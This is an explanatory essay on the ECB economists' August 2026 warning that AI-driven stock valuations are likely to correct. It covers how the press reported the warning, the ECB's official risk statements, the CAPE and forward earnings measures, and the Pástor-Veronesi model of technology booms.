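# The ECB's August 2026 warning that the AI boom could end in a stock market fall

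## What the August 2026 warning said and whether it was the ECB's

On 17 August 2026 five economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) argued on the bank's blog that share prices lifted by the boom in artificial intelligence (AI) are likely to fall, and that a sharp fall would have severe consequences for the euro area. In *The AI boom*, Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) concluded from research on earlier technological revolutions that "a correction of current stock market valuations is likely". Malin Andersson works on business cycles at the ECB, and Johannes Breckenfelder, Stefano Corradin, Kalin Nikolov and Maria Antonietta Viola work in its financial research division.

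Newspapers and technology sites picked up the August post at once, and by 20 August one of them had run a headline about an ECB warning of a "global stock market crash". The economists had not predicted one, and the ECB had not adopted the prediction they did make. The bank's own position is in other documents, mainly its twice-yearly *Financial Stability Review*, whose wording on AI changed considerably between November 2024 and November 2026.

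### The ECB, share prices and the words for a fall

The ECB is the central bank of the European Union countries that use the euro. Its main task is to keep prices stable, chiefly by setting interest rates. It also looks for weaknesses among banks, funds, insurers and pension funds, because trouble there can cut firms and households off from credit, and it reports on them in the Review. The ECB does not try to control share prices, but they concern it because a fall may force somebody to sell, default or stop lending.

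A share is a part of a company and of its future profits. A share index combines the prices of many companies into one number, usually weighting each company by its total market value. The S&P 500 covers 500 leading US companies, the Euro Stoxx 50 covers fifty large companies in the euro area, and the MSCI World covers companies across rich countries. The weighting means that a few very large firms can dominate an index. At present these are the Magnificent Seven: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. A saver in Lisbon or Vienna who buys a fund that copies a world index therefore puts a good deal of the money into these seven companies.

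What investors will pay for a share depends on the profits they expect and on the yearly return they require for waiting and for bearing risk. The simplest textbook version, for a company whose payouts to shareholders grow at a steady rate for ever, is:

price = next year's payout ÷ (required return − growth rate)

Suppose a company will pay out €5 per share next year, investors expect growth of 3% a year, and they require a return of 8%. The share is worth 5 ÷ (0.08 − 0.03), or €100. The price drops to about €83 if expected growth falls to 2%, or if expected growth stays at 3% but the required return rises to 9%. A higher required return has a larger effect on a company whose value lies further in the future. With a payout of €2 and expected growth of 6%, the share again starts at €100, but the same one-point rise in the required return cuts the price by a third. This formula is too crude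 for valuing Nvidia, but it shows that prices can fall while profits do well, and the August post is hard to follow without that point.

In market usage, a correction is a fall of at least 10% from a peak. A crash is a much larger and faster fall, with no agreed threshold. Both words describe observable price movements, whereas calling a market a bubble is a claim that prices are higher than expected profits justify. Shares can crash without a bubble, for instance when a war breaks out, and a bubble can in principle deflate slowly. Andersson and colleagues use "correction" more loosely, for any fall from the level valuations have reached.

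### The argument of the August post

The reasoning runs in seven steps.

1. US share valuations are close to their historical peak on the CAPE ratio, which compares prices with average earnings over the previous ten years. Euro area valuations have risen too, though less.
2. Booms built on a transformative technology have tended to end in a fall. The economists name the railways, electricity and radio in the 1920s, and the internet in the 1990s, and they take two explanations from the research literature. On the rational explanation, investors at first pay a high price for a chance at an enormous gain (Nvidia's shares have risen 20-fold since 2022), and if the technology fails, only one sector suffers. As adoption spreads, failure would hurt the whole economy. Investors can no longer avoid that risk by spreading their money, so they demand a higher risk premium, meaning extra return for bearing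 it. On the behavioural explanation, overconfident investors bid prices above what profits can support, and later lose their confidence.
3. Both explanations end in a fall. A correction is therefore likely whether or not today's prices are rational.
4. Euro area investors own many of the shares concerned, mostly through investment funds, which pool savings and buy securities with them. Households alone have about €440 billion in US technology shares, and may not know how concentrated their savings are.
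5. Funds can deepen a fall. When investors withdraw money, a fund sells what it can sell easily, and later whatever is left at distressed prices. That pushes prices down further and sets off more withdrawals.
6. European share prices have historically moved closely with American ones, so a US correction would reach Europe even where European shares are not expensive.
7. Governments and central banks have "markedly less room" than after the dot-com boom to soften the blow with lower interest rates or public spending.

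Only the first half of the warning is a forecast. In the rest, the economists describe what would follow for funds, European markets and policy if American shares fell sharply, which would be worth knowing even if the chance of such a fall were one in ten. A reader could accept all of that and still doubt that a correction is likely, or could expect Nvidia to fall but think the damage in Europe would be slight.

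Andersson and colleagues qualify the forecast heavily. They write that the timing is "unknowable in advance" and that boom-bust patterns are "only identifiable with hindsight". They also say that if AI turns out to be transformative enough, valuations could be much higher in the future than they are today, even after a correction. Suppose, for example, that an index at 100 today doubles to 200 over several years, then falls 30% to 140. The economists would have been right to expect a severe correction, but somebody who bought today and held through the fall would still be up 40%.

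The sentence that most newspapers quoted is stronger than the claim the economists go on to defend. A correction of *current* valuations suggests that prices will drop below their August 2026 level. The rational and behavioural explanations support only the weaker claim that valuations will pull back from wherever they have risen, which could be a far higher level. The forecast also has no date, size or stated probability, so no single year of rising prices could refute it. It still gives a household or an insurer reason to make sure it could live through a large fall at some point, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to sell in September.

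The economists also leave a point unresolved in the rational half of their argument. They allow that profit growth may be strong enough to outweigh the rising risk premium, and they draw a stylised path on which it does. A few lines later they write that both views imply a boom followed by a correction. The two statements are consistent if the correction on that path comes later and from a higher level, but the economists do not say so.

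The post is milder about Europe than its opening suggests. The economists first name "overexuberance" in euro area stock markets as one of two channels through which a correction would do harm, but they find little of it. Price-to-earnings ratios are well below American ones, the business climate in digital services does not seem exuberant, productivity in the information and communication sector is rising, and "old economy" companies dominate the exchanges. The economists call the euro area's AI transformation "steady if unspectacular". All that remains of this channel is the historical tendency of European shares to follow American ones, along with possible effects on confidence, financing conditions and hiring.

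### What the press kept, changed and added

The ECB prints a notice below every entry on its blog saying that the views are the authors' own and "do not necessarily represent the views" of the ECB or the Eurosystem, which comprises the ECB and the national central banks of the euro countries. Central banks do this so that their researchers can argue in public without committing the institution. Whether a news report mentioned the notice is a fair first test of how carefully the reporter read the original.

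Reuters did pass it on. Its report, as carried by the Cyprus Mail, also kept the unknowable timing, the remark about hindsight and the shortage of policy room. But it got two details wrong. It described the €440 billion as a holding of Magnificent Seven shares, where the economists had written of US technology shares. More seriously, it said prices might fall even if AI succeeds because profit hopes were too optimistic to meet, whereas the economists' rational explanation depends on the required return. The textbook formula subtracts the growth rate from the required return, and Reuters changed the growth rate instead of the required return. An investor who relies on the Reuters version might feel safe as long as Nvidia and Microsoft beat their earnings forecasts. On the economists' account, prices could still fall unless earnings were good enough to outweigh the rising premium.

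The Irish Examiner correctly attributed the warning to researchers in its headline, *AI rally set to trigger stock market correction, ECB researchers warn*. The newspaper also reported their point that an adjustment should be expected even if valuations are rational. It listed European over-exuberance among the dangers, as the researchers do in their introduction.

Technology sites went further. On 18 August TechSpot published *European Central Bank warns AI bubble burst could trigger systemic fallout* (2026). The article mentioned five economists but attributed most of their statements to the ECB or to "Europe's main banking institution", and it left out the notice. It called the burst "impending", although the economists had said that nobody can know the timing, and it wrote that the impact would spare no one "anywhere in the world". It also misread the step from one sector to the whole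 economy as a step from the United States to the rest of the world. TechSpot treated the bubble as a fact, but the economists had raised it as a question, and their case for a correction does not depend on the answer. The article was accurate in other places. For example, it kept the phrase about steady, unspectacular European adoption and correctly described the €440 billion as US technology equities.

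The word "crash" came from TechCentral, an Irish site, two days later, in Kitson (2026), *ECB warns that AI boom could lead to global stock market crash*. The article opens with the bank's supposed concern that investment in AI, rather than share valuations, may be unsustainable. It then describes a "speculative fever" reaching beyond the Magnificent Seven and a burst bubble that could destabilise the global economy. A photograph of the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, appears at the top, and the article ends with a quotation from her at a World Economic Forum event about Europe's need to avoid missing the AI revolution. The quotation is not about share prices, but a reader in a hurry could easily think she had joined in the warning.

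Andersson and colleagues use the word "crash" once, when they write that the euro area's smaller and cheaper technology sector limits the risk of a "home-grown crash". They also write that a US fallout "would not remain a US problem". This gives TechCentral's reading some support, since somebody who believes that stock markets move together may well infer a worldwide fall, but Andersson and colleagues don't draw that inference themselves.

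By the autumn, the attribution had become even less clear. In *ECB varnar*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, Johan Colliander (2026) listed the August post in a passage about the ECB's repeated warnings on AI. He credited the post to ECB economists but the €440 billion figure to the ECB's own calculations.

### The ECB's official position

The ECB speaks officially on these matters through speeches by members of its board and through the Review. Its staff prepare the Review with a committee drawn from the European Union's central banks, and the vice-president signs the foreword. The ECB's aim in these communications is different in kind from what the five economists did in August. Fell, Gardó and colleagues (2026), in *From dictionaries to AI*, an article in the May 2026 Review, wrote that communication about financial stability is meant to identify vulnerabilities and explain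 how the financial system would fare if a shock came, not "to forecast financial crises, let alone predict their precise timing".

A vulnerability, in this sense, is a feature that would make a shock worse, such as a fund promising savers their money back the next day while holding bonds that take weeks to sell. When the ECB names a vulnerability, it is saying that a shock would do more damage because of it, not that a shock is likely. Fell and colleagues use the pandemic as an example. Nobody at the ECB could have predicted its timing or form, but earlier Reviews had already pointed to some of the weaknesses it exposed. A Review that was right may also look wrong afterwards because the shock never arrived, the weakness unwound gradually, or somebody acted in time.

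This standard suits a central bank because a conditional warning is nearly as hard to refute as an undated forecast. A better reason for the restraint, which Fell and colleagues also give, is that the tone of such statements can itself move markets. A central bank that announced a likely fall in share prices might help cause it. Five researchers writing under a disclaimer would run less of that risk if reporters kept the disclaimer.

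An outsider therefore learns little from the mere presence of a warning in a Review. Fell and colleagues scored the tone of all 43 issues from 2004 to 2025 with three methods. Using the most selective, a generative AI model, they found that about half of all sentences contain an explicit judgement on risk. They link the generally negative scores to the publication's focus on what could go wrong. Changes from one issue to the next are more informative, and there have been several on AI.

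The ECB had already used the word "bubble" in November 2024. In its press release, *Euro area financial stability vulnerabilities remain elevated in a volatile environment* (2024), it said high valuations and concentration made markets "more susceptible to sudden corrections", and in its presentation slides it warned that trouble at one of a handful of firms could become systemic. The Review itself mentioned "the possibility of an AI-related asset price bubble". Reuters' headline, *ECB warns of 'bubble' in AI stocks as funds deplete cash buffers*, left out that this was a possibility, much as headlines would in August 2026.

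A year later, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2025* (2025) listed stretched valuations in concentrated markets among the three main risks, and its foreword said disappointing AI earnings could turn sentiment abruptly. But the ECB was almost reassuring about the companies themselves, and explicitly contrasted 2025 with 2000. Investors in the dot-com years had pushed up the shares of unprofitable firms to levels that were hard to explain. The big technology companies of 2025 had high profit margins, strong earnings growth, other lines of business and "little debt", and the ECB wrote that these strengths explained their high valuations.

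The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026) focused on war in the Middle East and energy prices. It described share valuations as still "stretched by historical standards" and now presented AI as a risk in two ways. Investors had sold software shares early in the year because they feared AI would make existing businesses obsolete, while the value of AI-related firms depended on what the ECB called a positive AI narrative continuing. The ECB also saw a "fair risk" that market sentiment could deteriorate, which is the closest it comes to giving a probability in this series of reviews. It based that judgement on geopolitical, fiscal and economic dangers that markets seemed to underestimate, and AI was one of several possible triggers.

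The official wording hardened after the August post. Boris Vujčić, who had succeeded Luis de Guindos as ECB vice-president, gave a speech in Frankfurt on 16 November titled *Risks and resilience in the euro area financial system* (2026). Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026), a Dow Jones report of the speech, quotes the key passages. In the speech, AI and government debt stood out as risks compared with a year earlier. Vujčić said second thoughts about AI among investors "may trigger an abrupt repricing in markets" and heavy losses, followed by withdrawals from funds and forced sales. He added that first-time share sales by technology companies were on course to pass their dot-com record relative to the size of the US economy, and that such surges "have often coincided with market peaks". He came close to forecasting a market fall,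 but did not forecast one. Reporters again strengthened the language a little. The Brussels Times' *European Central Bank warns rush toward AI could prove costly for investors* (2026) opens by describing valuations as "increasingly hard to justify", while the sentence Dow Jones quotes has valuations resting on extraordinary earnings growth and an outlook that "remains highly uncertain".

Two days later, the ECB's press release for the new Review, *Risks from AI valuations, fiscal imbalances and geoeconomic tensions weigh on financial stability outlook* (2026), put AI valuations first in its title. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2026* (2026), Vujčić wrote that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations for AI-related firms". The 2025 reassurance about low debt was gone, and the foreword describes AI firms as continuing to increase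 their borrowing. Financing worries or cheaper AI models could undermine the earnings expectations, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

The ECB now largely agrees with its five economists' August argument about what would follow a correction. Vujčić's speech covers forced selling by funds, and the Review covers the danger of losses spreading across borders. The ECB and the economists differ on how likely a correction is. Vujčić says a repricing "may" happen, and the Review's foreword refers to a "potential correction in AI-related assets", to which it says banks have no material direct exposure. Neither the foreword nor the speech, as quoted by Dow Jones, calls a correction likely. On 2 December Vujčić again stressed resilience, describing banks as sound and non-banks as weaker, and made a case for keeping capital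 buffers in place, according to EconoTimes' *ECB's Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026).

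## What share price measures show

The August post starts from the claim that American shares are close to their most expensive ever. That is true on the measure the economists chose. On another measure that investors use every day, the S&P 500 was cheaper in November 2026 than its average over the previous ten years. Both measures use the same share prices and differ only in which profits they compare them with.

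### How the CAPE ratio works

The most familiar valuation measure divides a share price by the company's earnings over the past twelve months. It works badly in a recession. In 2008 and 2009 American earnings fell faster than share prices, and the ratio for the whole market rose into triple digits, so shares looked wildly expensive just as they were becoming cheap. Advisor Perspectives (2026), an investment research site, traces the remedy to Benjamin Graham and David Dodd, who noticed the same problem around the crash of 1929 and proposed averaging earnings over several years. Robert Shiller, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, later settled on ten years and corrected for inflation:

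CAPE = share price ÷ average yearly earnings over the previous ten years, with price and earnings both in today's money

Suppose an index stands at 4,000. After adjusting for inflation, its companies earned $60 a year per unit of the index for five years, then $140 a year for the next five. Average earnings over the ten years are $100, so the CAPE ratio is 40. Using only the latest year's earnings, the ratio is about 29. This lower ratio is the better guide if $140 is the new normal, but it understates how expensive shares are if a boom has temporarily raised earnings.

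### The level in 2026

Leger's *Shiller CAPE Ratio* (2026), an article for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, gives the published reading closest to the August post. It puts the ratio at 40.3 on data to 9 September. The record is 44.2, from December 1999, and the average since 1881 is 17.8. The ratio was about 33 in September 1929, just before the crash, according to Shiller's data. EMARKETER's *The S&P 500's AI-Driven Market Valuations Exceed 1929 Pre-Crash Levels* (2026) shows that the market had already passed that level by July 2026.

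These readings are approximate, even though they are given to one or two decimal places. Advisor Perspectives calculated 39.5 for June 2026, while Multpl's *Shiller PE Ratio* (2026) showed 41.43 on 12 June. The gap probably comes partly from comparing a monthly average price with a single day's price, and partly from estimating earnings that companies have not yet reported.

The ratio of the S&P 500 to its average earnings was roughly 39 on 4 December. Advisor Perspectives notes that the ratio would drop below 10 only if the index fell below 1,876, which implies average earnings of about $188. The index closed near 7,300 on 4 December, judging by the returns that Ro (2026) calculates from that day in *Wall Street's 2027 outlook for the stock market*. The ratio may be slightly below 39 because a few more months of high profits have entered the average since June.

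How far this is above normal depends on which years are averaged. GuruFocus' *Shiller PE* (2026) gives an average of 27.5 for the past twenty years, and Leger gives 32.6 for the past ten. If earnings stood still, share prices would fall 19% if the ratio returned from 40.3 to its ten-year average, and 56% if it returned to its average since 1881.

Andersson and colleagues plot the ratio of share prices to earnings for the euro area but don't quote a figure. Their chart is weak evidence of how expensive European shares are compared with their own past. According to its note, they divide the price of the Euro Stoxx 50 by the earnings of "Market Equity", which appears to be a broader index. If the fifty large companies doubled their profits and share prices while smaller companies stagnated, the ratio would rise even though investors were paying no more per euro of profit. The mismatch could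 also hide a real rise in valuations. The American line doesn't have this problem, because its price and earnings come from the same index. The economists' conclusion that European shares are cheaper than American ones doesn't rest on this chart alone.

### Prices against next year's profits

The forward price-earnings ratio divides the price by the earnings that analysts expect over the next twelve months. The S&P 500's ratio was 17.7 on 5 November 2026, its lowest since November 2023, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026), a financial news site citing the investor Charlie Bilello. That was below its five-year average of 19.8 and its ten-year average of 19.1. Bilello attributes the low ratio to earnings estimates having risen 34% during the year while prices rose only 7%.

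This change was recent. In May the ECB still found that forward ratios in most markets worldwide were high compared with their range since 2005. Bilello's growth figures imply that the American ratio was about 22 at the start of the year.

By early December analysts expected the companies in the index to earn $427.70 per unit in 2027, according to MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026). That is more than twice the average of about $188 used in the CAPE ratio. An index of 7,300 is 17 times the first figure and 39 times the second. If companies keep earning $428 a year after inflation, the CAPE ratio will fall to 17 over the next decade without any fall in prices, as the years of lower earnings drop out of the average. If $428 turns out to be the peak of an investment boom, the ratio of 39 will have been the better guide.

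Analysts tend to overestimate earnings. The data firm FactSet, cited by MarketWatch, found that over 25 years, forecasts made a year ahead were 5.9% too high on average, and too high in 16 of the 25 years. Correcting for an error of that size would raise the forward ratio only from 17 to 18, but a larger miss, of the kind that comes with a recession, would raise it far more. A low forward ratio can also mean that investors don't believe the forecasts. Ro interprets some of the year's decline in the ratio this way, and notes that rising estimates and falling multiples give conflicting signals about the outlook.

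### How much of the index depends on AI

A few companies account for an unusually large share of the market. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025) used JP Morgan's list of thirty AI-affected companies, which includes some utilities and property firms as well as technology companies. Their share of the S&P 500's value rose from 26% in late 2022 to 44% in October 2025. If those thirty companies lost half their value and nothing else moved, the index would fall 22%, compared with 13% in late 2022.

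They were also expensive, with a median forward ratio of 31, compared with 19 for the wider index. The Bank of England named them as the main reason for the high CAPE ratio. A news page of the crypto exchange MEXC reports a similar comparison from the ECB's November 2025 Review, in which large technology companies accounted for 31.1% of the index's value but 20.8% of its earnings. On those figures, investors were paying about 1.7 times as much per dollar of earnings for large technology companies as for the rest of the index.

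A company can dominate an index because it earns a great deal, so concentration does not show that shares are overpriced. But it does mean that if investors misjudge one industry, they misjudge the whole market. The ECB judged in May 2026 that concentration had risen further, and in November it wrote of "extreme market concentration" in American technology and AI firms, as quoted in Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).

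### Why a high multiple is fragile

The textbook formula from the previous section can be rearranged to give a multiple instead of a price:

price ÷ next year's dividends = 1 ÷ (r − g)

Here r is the return investors require and g is the growth rate of dividends. If r − g is 2.5%, shares trade at 40 times dividends. If r − g rises to 3.5%, because investors require a return one percentage point higher or expect dividend growth one point lower, the multiple drops to about 29 and the price falls 29%. In a market trading at 15 times dividends, r − g is about 6.7%, and the same one-point rise lowers the price by only 13%.

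At a given multiple of earnings, share prices are even more sensitive to r − g when companies retain some of their profits. If companies pay out half, a price of 40 times earnings is 80 times dividends, so r − g is only 1.25%, and a one-point rise in it cuts the price by 44%. These percentages are only illustrations, but expensive markets are more sensitive in more realistic models too.

Société Générale, one of the banks whose forecasts Ro collects, attributes the 2026 fall in American price-to-earnings multiples to a rise of about one percentage point in ten-year government bond yields, along with a stronger dollar and higher oil prices. The forward price-to-earnings ratio fell by about a fifth, but earnings estimates rose by a third, so the index still gained. If the estimates had stayed flat, share prices would have fallen by about a fifth too.

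### What the CAPE ratio has predicted

John Campbell, a Harvard economist, and Shiller tested the ratio in a series of papers that began in 1988. They used a regression, a statistical method for fitting a line through past data:

real return over the next ten years = a + b × log(CAPE today) + error

The estimate of b was negative, meaning that high ratios tended to come before decades of poor returns. The ratio explained roughly a third to two-fifths of the variation in ten-year returns, depending on the sample, but only a few per cent of the variation in one-year returns. The ten-year result is good for a forecast of share returns, though it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

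The sample is also smaller than it looks, because monthly American data going back to the nineteenth century contain only about fourteen decades that don't overlap. There is even less evidence about ratios as high as today's. Tully (2021), in *A key stock market metric, Robert Shiller's CAPE ratio*, counted 21 months out of 1,798 with a reading above 40, nearly all of them during the dot-com boom. A forecast for a market at 40 therefore relies partly on one episode and partly on extending a trend line fitted mostly to lower ratios.

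Leger uses a model of this kind to estimate that the S&P 500 will return 1.3% a year over the next 16 years, or about 23% in total before inflation. If inflation averaged 2%, an investor would lose purchasing power. Leger also says that valuations are poor predictors of returns over one to five years, and that a high CAPE ratio does not signal an imminent crash.

In December 1996, Campbell and Shiller told the board of the Federal Reserve that the ratio pointed to poor returns. The S&P 500 then doubled in a little over three years. It stayed above its level on the day they spoke even during the collapse after 2000, and fell below that level only in early 2009. An investor who sold on their warning and kept the money in bonds would have waited more than twelve years for a chance to buy back at the old price.

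Results after the next reading above 40 were mixed. When Tully wrote in November 2021, the ratio was 40.13 and the index was near 4,703. Within a year the index had dropped by about a quarter, but by 4 December 2026 it was 55% higher than on the day of the article, before dividends and inflation. Dimensional, a fund manager that benefits when clients stay invested, calculates that American shares gained almost 49% after inflation between January 2021 and November 2025, again from a high starting ratio. Five years is too short to refute a ten-year forecast, but an investor who borrowed money to bet on a fall could have been ruined in that time.

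The CAPE ratio gives reason to expect weak returns over a decade or more. It is much weaker evidence for the August post's statement that a correction is "likely", because a decade of weak returns can come from a crash, two smaller falls, or flat prices while profits grow.

### Objections to the measure

American accounting rules make companies write down assets that have lost value but generally do not let them write up assets that have gained, so a bad year looks worse in the accounts than it once did. Jeremy Siegel, an economist at the Wharton School, has argued that this lowers the ten-year average of earnings and exaggerates the CAPE ratio. Advisor Perspectives tested this by removing the collapse in earnings during the financial crisis, and the ratio's historical average fell only from 16.6 to 16.5. That is a weak test, because a long average hides what happened to the readings just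 after 2008. However, the crisis years are no longer in the ten-year window, so they cannot be inflating the ratio in 2026. The bias may still add something, but companies have not had a comparable wave of write-downs since the crisis.

The objection about interest rates was strong in 2020, but low rates can no longer explain a CAPE ratio of 40. When safe bonds pay almost nothing, investors can reasonably accept a lower return on shares and so pay a higher price for them. Shiller accounts for this with the excess CAPE yield, which is the earnings yield (1 ÷ CAPE) minus the yield on a ten-year government bond after inflation. In April 2026 GuruFocus put the CAPE ratio at 38.7, an earnings yield of about 2.6%, and the excess yield at only 1.49%. Bond yields have risen this year, and any rise since April will have narrowed the gap further. Advisor Perspectives likewise finds a ten-year yield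 of 4.14% closer to conditions in the tech bubble than to the years of very low rates after the financial crisis. Shares looked even worse against bonds in December 1999, when the earnings yield was 2.3% and a ten-year American bond paid more than 6%.

The index has also shifted since 1929 from railways and steelmakers toward software and chip firms, which have higher margins and better growth prospects. A higher normal ratio is reasonable for such companies, which is a good argument for comparing 40 with the recent averages of 27.5 or 32.6 instead of 17.8, though 40 is still above both. The shift also makes the index more sensitive to r and g, because these companies' value depends more on distant profits.

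The best objection to the CAPE ratio is that earnings are growing too fast for a ten-year average to be informative. Ro puts growth at about 34% in 2026, with about 16% expected in 2027. Profits from 2017, before the AI boom, reveal little about what Nvidia or Microsoft will earn in 2028. Defenders of the ratio answer that it uses past profits on purpose, because profits at the top of a boom have usually looked permanent at the time. A valuation ratio can't settle this disagreement, which depends on whether the profits last.

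### What lies behind Nvidia's rise

The August post offers Nvidia's shares, up 20-fold since 2022, as an example of investors paying for a small chance of an enormous gain. The example can be tested, since any rise in a share price splits into two parts:

growth in price = growth in earnings × change in the multiple

EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026) reports Yardeni Research's split of the index's gain into changes in expected earnings and in the valuation multiple. Between January and 21 October 2026, expected earnings rose 31% and the multiple fell 13.5%. Together, these changes give the index's gain of 13.3% (1.31 × 0.865 = 1.133).

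Nvidia's annual profit grew about 27-fold, from about $4.4 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to about $120 billion in the year to January 2026, the last full year before the post. The number of shares hardly changed, so if the price rose 20-fold, the price-to-earnings ratio fell by about a quarter.

That starting year makes profit growth look larger, because Nvidia's profits were unusually low after a slump in sales of gaming chips. The year before, the company earned about $9.8 billion. Measured from that figure, profit grew about 12-fold and the multiple rose by about 60%. The economists do not say which day in 2022 they count from, and the shares lost about half their value during that year, so the split between profit growth and the higher multiple is only approximate. With either starting year, most of the rise in the share price matches growth in profits Nvidia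 has already made.

This makes Nvidia a poor illustration of the economists' point. Uncertainty about a huge payoff may well help explain why investors paid so much for modest profits in 2022, but the 20-fold rise since then seems to come mostly from the profits they hoped for. The shares are not necessarily safe at today's price. Even at an ordinary multiple of profits, investors are betting that Nvidia's extraordinary profits, which come from its customers' spending on data centres, will continue.

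### The case that earnings justify the prices

The Bank of England cites a 2025 study by Albori and colleagues at the Bank of Italy, which found that the valuations of AI companies were justifiable if their earnings grew as expected. The Bank of England also noted that the usual valuation ratios leave out expected growth, and said today's valuations could even prove too low if AI turns out to be as transformative as some of its developers predict. In May 2026 the ECB noted that most of the large American technology firms were still meeting or beating forecasts.

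Whether these share prices are justified depends on future growth, and the Bank of England lists several reasons it might not appear: slower technical progress, slower adoption, users who won't pay enough, or shortages of power and chips. A cheaper way to build AI would also hurt companies that sell computing capacity. Their shares fell in January 2025 when the Chinese firm DeepSeek released an efficient model.

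There is also reason to be careful with profits already reported. When a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, it deducts about $2 billion a year in depreciation from its profits. The chipmaker books the full $10 billion as revenue immediately. If it keeps $6 billion of that as profit, the two companies' combined profit rises by $4 billion in the first year, before any customer has paid for an AI service. In each of the next four years, the $2 billion charge remains, and the chipmaker needs a new order to repeat its gain. Ro expects these depreciation charges to reduce earnings increasingly as growth in AI infrastructure spending slows. Forward ratios are lowest when this effect raises profits most, so I would give the 17.7 less weight than people who rely on it do, though the profits behind it are far too large to dismiss as an accounting illusion.

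## The theory that rational prices can rise and then fall

Under the rational explanation in the August post, share prices could fall even if AI companies' profits last. Andersson and colleagues take this idea from Pástor and Veronesi (2009), two finance professors at the University of Chicago. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, they built a model in which sensible investors push up the share prices of innovative companies and later lower them because the technology succeeds and everyone comes to depend on it. The paper won the Ross Prize for financial economics in 2025. FARFE, the foundation that awards the prize, said in its *Press Release Announcing the Ninth Ross Prize* that the same pattern "may be emerging again" with AI shares.

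The model explains how a boom and bust could happen without anybody being foolish. It doesn't forecast one, and in March 2026 two economists argued that prices don't even fall in its more realistic version.

### Why uncertainty can raise a share price

An example in Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) uses the textbook formula for share prices. If a company pays a dividend of $1 a share, investors require a return of 10%, and dividends are certain to grow by 5% a year, the share is worth $20. If growth is instead equally likely to be 1% or 9%, average growth is still 5%, but the share is worth $11.11 at 1% growth and $100 at 9%, which averages $55.56.

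Uncertainty raises the share's value because fast growth adds far more than slow growth takes away. Andersson and colleagues call this "option value", because an option to buy a share also has a limited loss and a possible gain with no fixed limit. Beltratti and Bezzecchi (2026) interpret AI share prices this way in *AI, the market, and the value of possible worlds*. Such prices are also volatile. If the chance of fast growth in the example falls from 50% to 40%, the share price falls 16%, from $55.56 to $46.67, although neither possible outcome has changed.

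All this assumes that investors can spread the risk. An investor with small stakes in fifty unrelated inventions can expect a few large successes to make up for the failures, and so has little reason to demand extra return for the uncertainty of any one of them. The investor has more reason to demand it if all fifty inventions depend on the same technology, as do the investor's job, house price and pension.

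### How the model works

Pástor and Veronesi imagine an economy with a single typical investor, who cares about wealth W at a final date:

satisfaction = W^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ)

The symbol γ stands for risk aversion. The higher it is, the more a loss hurts compared with the pleasure of an equal gain. The paper assumes γ is above 1 and uses 4 in its main simulations.

At first there is only the "old economy". Its capital B grows at a rate ρ, its productivity, which wanders around a long-run average ρ̄:

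change in B = ρ × B × dt

change in ρ = φ × (ρ̄ − ρ) × dt + random shock

Here dt is a short interval of time, and φ is the speed at which productivity returns to its average. Then somebody invents a new technology. If the whole economy adopted it, the long-run average would change from ρ̄ to ρ̄ + ψ, where ψ is the technology's productivity advantage. Nobody knows ψ, which comes from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation s, so the technology is as likely to make the economy less productive as more.

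Adopting at once would be a gamble with no expected gain, so the investor tries the technology in a "new economy" too small to affect anyone's wealth. Its results gradually reveal ψ. Good results raise the best estimate of the advantage, m, and bad results lower it. The uncertainty s shrinks over time according to a fixed rule:

1/s² now = 1/s² at the start + (φ ÷ size of the new economy's own shocks)² × years of learning

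Learning is slow. With the paper's main numbers, s falls only from 4% to about 3.5% in eight years. The investor must then decide, irreversibly, whether to convert the whole economy. The rule is to adopt if

m ≥ −log(1−κ) ÷ A + ½ × (γ−1) × A × s²

The conversion destroys a fraction κ of capital. A is a little less than the number of years left to enjoy the advantage, because productivity adjusts gradually. The first term compensates for the lost capital and the second for risk. With the paper's numbers, the technology must be expected to add about 4 percentage points of extra productivity a year, mostly to compensate for risk.

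The decision matters a great deal for the companies that already use the technology. Pástor and Veronesi compare their market value with their capital, or book value, just after a narrow decision either way:

if the economy does not adopt: market ÷ book = K × exp(A×m + ½ × A² × s²)

if the economy adopts: market ÷ book = K × exp(A×m + ½ × (1−2γ) × A² × s²)

K collects terms that are the same in both cases, and exp is the exponential function. Uncertainty raises the value without adoption but lowers it with adoption, because 1 − 2γ is negative. With the paper's main numbers, a company is worth only about a fifth as much when the technology is narrowly adopted as when it is narrowly rejected, even though the company's own expected profits are practically identical.

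### A simplified example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from the paper. Suppose the yearly productivity advantage has mean 0 and standard deviation 5%, and lasts 20 years. There is no other growth or discounting, and risk aversion is 1, slightly outside the range the paper allows.

In a simple example with two equally likely outcomes, the company's advantage is either +5% or −5% a year for 20 years. At +5%, the company ends up worth 2.72 times as much as an ordinary one, and at −5%, 0.37 times as much. The average is 1.54. A full bell curve also includes a few much bigger successes, which raise the average to exp(0.5), or 1.65. Investors who can spread the risk will therefore pay 65% more than they would for an ordinary company.

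If the whole economy runs on the technology, everyone is poor when it disappoints, and an extra euro is worth much more to a poor investor than to a rich one. With risk aversion of 1, a euro in the bad outcome counts 7.4 times as much as a euro in the good one (2.72 ÷ 0.37). Investors therefore price the share as if the bad outcome had an 88% chance and the good one 12%, which gives a value of 0.65. With the full bell curve instead of just two outcomes, the value is exp(−0.5), or 0.61.

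The share has lost 63% of its value, from 1.65 to 0.61, with no change in what anyone expects the technology to deliver. Better news could offset this loss. If the expected advantage rose by 5 percentage points a year, the value would be multiplied by exp(20 × 0.05), or 2.72, which would return it to 1.65. At a risk aversion of 4, however, the expected advantage would have to rise by 20 points. The outcome therefore depends heavily on risk aversion, which nobody can observe directly.

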